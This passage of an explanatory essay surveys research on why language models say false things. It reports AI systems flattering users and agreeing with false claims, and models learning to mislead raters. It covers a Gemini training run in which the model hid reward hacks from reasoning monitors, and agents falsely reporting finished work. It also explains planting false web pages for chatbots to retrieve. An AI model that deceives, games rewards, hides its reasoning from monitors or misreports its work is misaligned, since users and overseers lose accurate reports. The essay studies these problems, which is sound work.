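A model can learn to agree with a false claim nearly every time, even though four in ten raters preferred the correction. The same thing happens if developers don't change the model but have it draft several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. With ten drafts, at least one would agree with the user 89% of the time, and the user would then see an agreeing answer, because agreeing drafts always score highest in this example.

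The example assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score, but in practice scores vary. Shapira and colleagues show that if a few agreeing answers score extremely well, strong training can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average than agreeing answers.

The effect also depends on how the chatbot behaves before training. If it never agrees with the false claim, training has no such answers to reinforce, and if it is nearly certain of the truth, it will usually change very little. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this predicted whether the chatbot would become more sycophantic.

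In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

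### When models become sycophantic

If human ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear mostly in the training stage that uses them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three fairly small models with copies available from each stage of training. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Preference training, which uses comparisons between answers, comes next. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

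They used three tests. In the first, the model answered a medical or mathematical question correctly, and the researchers recorded whether a series of rebuttals made it switch to a wrong answer. In the second, a user described his background and opinions and asked the model which side it took on a related question. The third measured flattery and evasion in personal advice, including advice to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The table shows scores averaged across the three models.

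| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped a right answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreed with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattery and evasion in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the rise on the last two tests. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy probably results more from developers' choice of training data than from people's preferences.

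Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In two of the three models, supervised fine-tuning examples produced the pattern about as strongly, on average, as the preference data did, but there were far more fine-tuning examples. For every model, the four datasets that produced it most strongly all came from supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that supervised fine-tuning is a source of the sycophancy, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence doesn't prove causation.

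I would not clear human preferences on this evidence.

Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, so its disagreements fell by nearly half. Developers also use other chatbots to write many of the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those chatbots learned to please raters, a new model can pick up the habit by imitating them. Influences other than ratings also matter late in training. OLMo 3's biggest increase in agreement after supervised fine-tuning, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came in the stage that used automatically checked answers.

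Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the answer depends on what counts as sycophancy. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five families. Sometimes the question came with a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". At other times, the user objected after the model answered.

Claims in the question already moved every base model's answers towards what was claimed, and a professor's claims moved them further than those of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Much of the effect came from just mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as far towards B as the professor's statement did.

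Models mostly began giving in to objections after post-training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models usually kept their right answers. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of the right answers they had little confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. They gave in even more often when the user suggested another answer. They switched to a wrong answer 61–100% of the time when the user suggested it in reply, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came with the question. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, because most of these models gave in almost as readily when they had been confident as when they hadn't.

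Preference training had no consistent effect on whether models dropped an answer after an objection that gave no reason. It made Tülu 3 less likely to do so and OLMo 2 more likely.

Yang and colleagues' base models, by contrast, dropped right answers more often than the post-trained ones. This may be because their rebuttals included justifications and citations, which a base model might well follow if it treats claims in its context as evidence. Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reasons. Neither paper covers today's leading models, which are much larger and usually reason at length before answering.

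### Wrong answers that persuade

Training on ratings can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

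The models had learned to defend wrong answers about the passage with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed people's simple tests more often. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, but an error that a rater misses earns the same reward as a right answer, so training makes such errors more common. The experiment used small models and hurried judges, and careful experts would presumably catch more of the errors.

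In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words such as "some experts suggest", unverified claims, and paltering, as in the chatbot's praise of a risky fund.

They also devised a "Bullshit Index", which is one minus the strength of the correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. A model that always says what it believes scores 0, and so does one that always says the opposite, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. Training on human feedback raised the index from 0.38 to nearly 1, while user satisfaction rose by 48%. In a simulated shop, the assistant sometimes had no information about whether a product had a feature the customer wanted. In those cases, it said the product had the feature about a fifth of the time before the training and more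 than four-fifths of the time afterwards.

The index compares a model's claims with its own beliefs, so the rise suggests that the model became less honest rather than less knowledgeable. This result depends on how well the researchers measured belief. They used the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers, and post-training can distort those probabilities.

### Post-training also makes models more accurate

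Post-training often reduces false statements too. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on ratings made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved a great deal after training on human feedback. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasoned before answering.

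These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. Raters can easily recognise many popular misconceptions, and developers can write good examples of how to answer questions about them. But the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a few minutes to find a subtle mistake in a program or a long text. Ratings should therefore improve accuracy most where raters know the answer or can check it easily, and may do harm where they can't.

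### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

A model can become more accurate and still lose its calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated base model gives 1874 a 60% chance of being Ekdahl's birth year and 1884 a 40% chance. Pretraining doesn't reward exaggerating these probabilities, because across many such cases the training penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the real frequencies.

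A reward for right answers instead encourages the model to always give the likelier answer. If it picks its answers at random in these proportions, it will be right (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 52% of the time in cases like this one. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of "1874" towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing more about Ekdahl. When the probability reaches 100%, the model's accuracy has risen by eight percentage points and its apparent confidence by forty. Ratings can have a similar effect if raters prefer a definite answer to a hedged one.

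OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after post-training. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.007 (less than one percentage point) in the base model to 0.074 after post-training.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in recent measurements on small open models. After post-training, the typical probability that a model gave to its chosen answer was between 89% and 100%, well above its accuracy. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on most of their tests. They measured how firmly models held their answers, not calibration directly, but a model that is typically 95% sure and right much less often is overconfident.

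A model can look less sycophantic because it is more confident in its original answers. If a user's suggestion shifts two models toward another answer by the same amount, the model that favored its original answer more strongly is less likely to switch. This helps it keep a right answer when the user makes a bad suggestion, but also makes it less likely to accept a correction when it is wrong.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its wording is not. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 35 of them right, but phrases every one as "The answer is X". Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a reader who takes each answer as certain will be wrong 15 times. Developers can train models to state their confidence accurately, but they have to reward that separately.

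### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that just prints the results its tests expect.

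According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably made it stop mentioning them.

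The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, but the model's reasoning had become a misleading guide to how often it hacked. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

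## Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

Raters reward many false answers because they can't tell that the answers are false. Developers would avoid this problem if they trained a model only on questions they could answer themselves and graded every answer correctly, but the model might still be dishonest when asked a question that nobody could check. It may have learned to say what its developers would accept instead of what it believes, since the two always match during this training.

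### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that people can't observe. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

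The security system can produce a good video by stopping a thief, or by letting the thief take the diamond and tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. People can't tell these videos apart, but the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict what the camera would show. Extra cameras would catch some tricks, but the owners would have to keep countering new ones from their own security system. It would be better to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room.

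To do this, developers could add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They would train it on simple break-ins, where a person watching can tell what happened, and hope it also answers honestly about complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. In the simple break-ins the person is always right, so both reporters get perfect scores. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people marking the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it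 copies those mistakes.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot that always says what the questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks for an important insight, it replies, "All problems are caused by your outgroup."

### A weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Each report gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining.

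They represent this as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Sunshine, *Y*, has arrows to the measurements because it affects them. The measurements and the question, *Q*, have arrows to the system's answer, *D*, because the system receives them before it answers. The reward, *U*, depends on the answer and on whatever the developers can check.

A variable is observable for the system if it has an arrow into *D*, and latent if it doesn't. Sunshine is latent, so the system can only infer it from the measurements. The developers see the same reports, so they can't observe sunshine either. They can reward the system for stating the temperature correctly, but they can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

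The "latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge" means hidden from the people asking. The AI system may observe a fact that they don't, or it may be better at inferring the fact from the same data. For example, a drone and its operator might both receive readings from the drone's laser scanner, but only the drone can use them to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

Training covers only some of the conditions the system could meet. Temperatures might average 10°C in the training reports but 20°C in a hotter country. Friedl and colleagues call each set of conditions a distribution, and call an agent "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, while the developers check answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from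 the other measurements.

### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for how the weather actually works and another for how the system believes it works. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* really equals *y*. It is honest if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations),

where Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability according to the system's own diagram. In other words, an honest answer is the system's best guess. This definition ignores confidence. A system that thinks sunshine is 51% likely counts as honest if it says "sunny" without any hint of doubt.

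An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or misunderstands the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats their call when they are wrong. Nobody with his information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call.

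If neither problem arises, an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Friedl and colleagues prove this for any sufficiently capable agent whose observations always settle the true value of *Y*. Their proof uses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier result that, under certain conditions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every distribution must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. When the observations settle *Y*, the correct model gives the true value a probability of 100%, so if the agent's probabilities are off by less than 50 percentage points, the true value must be its best guess. The weather reporter's honest answers may never become fully truthful, since temperature, rainfall and wind don't always settle whether the sun was out.

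Feedback can still favor honest answers from a system that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the developers could check for sunshine and gave one point for a right answer. A system that thought sunshine was 70% likely would expect 0.7 points for "sunny" and 0.3 for "not sunny", so it would do best to answer honestly. Random marking errors needn't change this. If the developers marked one answer in ten incorrectly at random, the expected scores would be 0.66 and 0.34.

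Predictable errors in feedback can reward dishonest answers. If the developers assume that every dry day is sunny, the system gets more reward for calling a dry, overcast day sunny. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict during training, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest. It will be an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator believes. This is like the human simulator, except that the evaluator needn't be human.

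### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. It has three conditions:

- The training reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions, but does under at least one other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

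Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Suppose an AI system's developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny. They train the system on reports from inland towns, where this is always true. On the coast, warm, dry days without wind are usually foggy, which the system knows but the developers don't.

| | Warm, dry, still day inland (training) | Warm, dry, still day on the coast |
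|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | "Sunny", full marks | "Foggy", its best guess |
| Evaluation simulator | "Sunny", full marks | "Sunny", which the developers would accept |

The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator believes. On the training distributions, exactly the same behaviour achieves both. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes therefore gets a perfect score in training, and an indifferent strategy could produce this agent. On at least one distribution outside training, the evaluator is wrong and the agent gives an answer it doesn't believe.

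The simulator has a wrong goal, not a false belief. More information about coastal fog wouldn't change its answer unless the developers had it too.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends largely on the condition of indifference, which means that training could produce any agent that gets full marks. If one of those agents is a simulator, then training could produce a simulator. The theorem doesn't show that this is likely, and it is consistent with a method that produces an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000. Christiano and colleagues likewise thought it unclear which reporter ordinary training would find. But the theorem does mean that developers can't tell from perfect marks alone whether they have an honest agent or a simulator.

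Economists know ways to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the winner receives the object. But a chatbot usually gets no reward for an honest answer once it is in use, so training has to give it a goal that leads to honesty without a reward.

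Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. These assumptions make the developers' task easier, so dropping them would be unlikely to fix feedback-based training.

### Making the evaluator better informed

Developers could try to make their feedback reliable in more situations. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the SmartVault and try to fool another person who is watching. The operator, who knows what happened, then grades the reporter's answers. A reporter that only imitated the watcher would get lower grades when the watcher was fooled.

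But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. The reporter would get a perfect score and still miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that people don't know. AI assistants could teach people more, but the predictor might learn such facts much faster than people could understand them, even with that help.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar principle to train an honest persona in a language model. If a reviewer who sees only the model's output could have written the training data, the persona can learn to imitate that reviewer. The method therefore gives the model that generates the data both a biased and an unbiased prompt, and identifies which one produced each response. This rules out imitating a reviewer who sees only the output, but the persona could still learn to imitate a better-informed one.

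In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that feedback will be flawed and tell the model how flawed it is. They trained a small model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. A label in the prompt stated this suggestibility. The researchers then set the label to 0%, a value that never appeared in training.

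With this label, the model's rate of wrongly agreeing with users averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's existing sycophancy. The test was also much easier than the problem of latent knowledge. Whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, correcting the user earned more, so training already rewarded honesty in some cases, and the label identified those cases for the model. The researchers could also check every sum. The experiment doesn't show how a model would answer a question that no real evaluator could mark if it were told to answer for an ideal one.

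### Preferring some reporters to others

Training may favour one reporter over another even when both get the same score. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the direct translator, and for each penalty they look for a case where it would fail.

Penalizing complexity might help because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But that dictionary could become very long. If the predictor represented the world as physical fields, the translator would have to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and eventually molecules into diamonds. Simulating a person might then be simpler.

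Penalising computation time is more promising, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, whereas a simulator also has to reproduce a person's reasoning. The penalty helps only if the training questions make that reasoning hard enough. Very hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, might be too hard for both reporters and so give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of questions would work.

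Developers could also check a reporter's answers for consistency. Suppose the same theft happens twice, and a fake screen in front of the camera rips in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions the theft only when the screen rips is probably simulating a person. But if developers penalise such inconsistencies, training may produce a reporter that keeps its false story consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this kind of cheating is always possible, though they aren't sure that it would always be easier than telling the truth.

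Another idea is to expose a human simulator by adapting it to predict other things about people, such as how uncertain they say they are. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simulator so scrambled that nobody could adapt it this way. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, the scrambled simulator would still be simpler and faster than an honest reporter.

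These objections show that the penalties could fail, not that they usually would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they counted a proposal as defeated if they could describe one plausible case where it fails. A developer who wanted only to improve the odds of honesty might still use some of the penalties.

### Systems built only to predict

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. Its central part estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training never rewards this part for the effects of its predictions on the world, so it has no direct incentive to please anyone.

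The system's training data separate facts from claims. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website stated this in a certain year, which is true even though the claim is false. The system must also treat the claim itself as a latent variable and estimate whether it is true, so that users can ask about the Earth rather than about what people say about it.

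Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the facts behind the claims because facts explain the data more compactly. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain many people's written statements about it. A system without the fact would have to account for each statement separately.

To an AI system, "the compound has this property" might come to mean something like "a well-informed person would conclude that it does". Both meanings fit the data equally well wherever well-informed people are right. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would clash with other evidence, such as measurements, translations and contradictory claims. That seems plausible for well-studied subjects, but less so for questions that nobody has been able to check. Bengio and colleagues treat their assumption as one that researchers need to test, for example by comparing the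 system's answers about a fact with its answers about what people claim.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify a training objective with only one best solution, so no other solution can score equally well. But even if training reached that solution, its statements might not mean what users think they mean. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of latent knowledge "is not fully resolved", because the system might hold information that it can't express in words. They argue that their case for the system's safety doesn't depend on fully solving this problem.

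### Looking at the reasons for an answer

The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings, because two agents that behave identically in training may compute their answers differently. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one such method. Researchers would first identify why the predictor normally forecasts that the diamond will appear on camera, which is that the diamond is in the vault. The next time the predictor made that forecast, they would check whether the reason was the same. If it wasn't, they would suspect that someone had tampered with the camera, even if they couldn't work out how.

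This approach needs normal cases for comparison. If an AI system proposes a cure for a disease that nobody has cured, there is no normal way for the cure to work. Researchers could still ask whether the patient looks healthy on camera for the normal reason, namely that the patient is healthy. The theorem doesn't settle whether they can reliably read such reasons from a real network, which is an empirical question.

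## How errors enter during use

A model that learned Marta Ekdahl's birth year correctly can still get it wrong because of something in its context window, such as a user's mistaken claim, a misleading web page or a wrong answer the model gave earlier in the conversation.

### What the user believes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he believes cracking his knuckles will give him arthritis, and then asks whether he believes it. The answer is yes, even though the belief is false, because the question is about what the user thinks and he has just said so. When Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o this question in *Belief in the Machine*, it replied that there was no way to tell.

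The KaBLE benchmark starts from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, law and medicine. Half are true, and the other half are the same sentences with a detail changed, such as a sentence that gives the origin of QR codes as the UK instead of Japan. Putting each sentence into 13 question templates gives 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the sentence is true. Others ask only whether a person holds a belief they have just stated, and the right answer is always yes.

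The 15 models in the first version of the study confirmed users' true beliefs 92.1% of the time, but their false beliefs only 54.4%. They scored 80.7% when the believer was a third person, James or Mary. The team later extended the study to 24 models. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the work with Suzgun, says that even newer models designed for reasoning had trouble. If a user says he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use, ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

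This fault differs from sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with a user who says that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, while a chatbot that fails KaBLE correctly rejects the claim but doesn't recognize that the user believes it. Zou thinks this matters because good advice depends on what the recipient believes. A tutor that corrects a pupil's claim about falling objects, but doesn't recognize that she believes it, may set her next exercise as though she had understood.

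Fixing one fault could make the other worse. If developers reward a model whenever it corrects a falsehood, it may learn to do so when nobody has asked. Sometimes the user also knows better than the model. In another of Suzgun and colleagues' examples, the user correctly believes that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. GPT-4o relied on outdated knowledge and did not even confirm that the user believed this.

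The score for false beliefs may be low partly because the question is odd. People rarely ask someone else "Do I believe that?", so a model could reasonably take it as an indirect request to check the claim. The higher score for James and Mary fits this explanation. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested 18 verbs rather than only "believe", along with instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking, and found that the wording made a difference.

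### Searching, selecting and summarising

A chatbot with web access first turns the user's question into search queries. The search engine returns titles and short extracts, and the chatbot chooses a few pages to open. Long pages use up the context window, so the chatbot may keep only the passages that seem most relevant. It then writes its answer from those passages, usually with links.

The search fails if nobody has put the answer online, or if the query finds the wrong Marta Ekdahl. The system may also pick a bad page, such as the joke about gluing cheese to a pizza, or open the right page and miss the relevant sentence. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in SAFE, an automatic fact-checker that reads only the search engine's extracts. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported.

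Finally, a model can have the right passage and still write something the passage doesn't support. HalluHard mainly tests for this. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up each source, opening the full document if necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions, and marks the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds any.

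The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
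| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search mainly reduced how often the models invented sources. With search, the rate of faulty references on research questions fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 still misdescribed its sources in 51.6% of claims, and Opus 4.5 in 29.5%. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

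Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to file formats. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model then has only a paper's real title and perhaps its abstract, and has to get the details from somewhere else.

A claim can count as a failure in these rates without being false. The judge fails a claim that its source only partly supports, and it fails a correct legal rule if the citation gives the wrong year. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a link in an answer is much better evidence that the source exists than that it supports the claim.

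The sources an AI system cites can be wrong more often than its answers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was true of the three lowest-ranked platforms in a study published by the firm First Page Sage in October 2026.

### Pages written to mislead

HalluHard compares a claim with its source, so it can't catch errors in the source. If a web page wrongly gives Ekdahl's birth year as 1874 and a model repeats this with a link, the claim passes. Someone can therefore get a chatbot to spread a falsehood by publishing a web page, without changing the model.

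Planting a false page for a model to retrieve should be easier than corrupting the model's training. The page could work as soon as a search engine lists it, whereas documents planted in training data have no effect until a developer collects them and trains on them. The page does have to rank well for the questions it targets, which is hard if they are about a popular subject such as arthritis but may be easy if they are about an obscure botanist. An attacker could also post the same claim on several sites, so that the model finds what looks like independent confirmation.

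The damage is easier to undo, however. The model's weights haven't changed, so the error should go away once the page drops out of the search results.

In May 2026, according to Voss, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for harmful hallucinations in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The court treated an overview as Google's "own statement", which removed the protection search engines have for displaying other people's pages. The same reasoning may also make it hard for Google to blame a planted page that its system repeated accurately.

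### One early error in a long conversation

A model's input also includes its own earlier answers. Suppose Ekdahl published her first paper in 1909, and the model begins a conversation by giving the misprinted year for her birth.

| The user asks | If the model first said 1884 | If the model first said 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| How old was she when her first paper came out? | 25 | 35 |
| Why did she start so late? | The user has no reason to ask | She spent her twenties nursing her father |

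The subtraction is right in both columns. The model made up the story about her father, but the user's question prompted it, and he asked that question only because of the model's first mistake. If he now asks whether 1874 is correct, the conversation contains two more answers that seem to fit it.

Errors can build up in this way even if the model is as good at the third question as it was at the first. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of containing a new error, and every answer relies on the one before. The chance that an answer is wrong is 20% on the first turn, 1 − 0.8² = 36% on the second and 1 − 0.8³ = 49% on the third. Real follow-up questions often depend on only part of an earlier answer, so errors should usually spread more slowly.

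In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns for legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes, because the same faulty citations kept reappearing. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest rate of repetition, with 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (about 20%) appearing again in later turns. The lowest rate was about 4%.

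Repetition probably explains only part of the rise, since most of the faulty references never reappeared. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because a conversation about a paper tends to move from its main idea to its details. A researcher could separate the two explanations by replacing the model's first answer with a correct one and asking the same follow-up questions. If the later answers improved, that would suggest the early error had contributed to the later ones.

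Programming conversations showed the opposite trend, with fewer hallucinations in later turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing a single function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure artworks, little-cited papers and works that don't exist, to see when models guess. Models abstained more often when the work was fictitious, and had more trouble with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. This explanation fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to answer about a made-up man but guessed about a scientist whose name it recognised. It also suggests that a user who keeps asking for more detail about a real but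 little-known subject is likely to get invented answers.

Reasoning before answering made some models hallucinate less. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning and 28.8% with a little, but it rose to 33.5% at the medium setting before falling to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% however much it reasoned. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to write more detailed answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

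### Answers that change from day to day

Starting a new conversation clears earlier mistakes, but it may also produce a different answer to the same question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) examines the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked whether the answers were accurate, up to date and consistent, how openly the chatbots dealt with sources and uncertainty, and whether they treated political questions fairly.

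Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Several models also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. For example, England charges for prescriptions, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland don't. When a user asks whether he has to pay but doesn't say where he lives, a careful response would be to ask him or explain the difference.

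An AI system's answer to the same question can change overnight because the system samples tokens at random, because the search engine returns different pages, or because the developer has updated the system. A record of one answer per day can't easily distinguish between these causes. Asking the question fifty times in an hour would help, because the web and the system are unlikely to change much in that time, so most of the variation would come from random sampling. Someone who asks only once sees one confident answer and can't tell that it would have been different the day before.

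### Agents' reports on their own work

After a long task, an agent reports what it did, and the user or another agent may rely on that report. If the agent reports that its program passed every test when it didn't, anyone who builds on the program starts from a false belief. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely reported finishing it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

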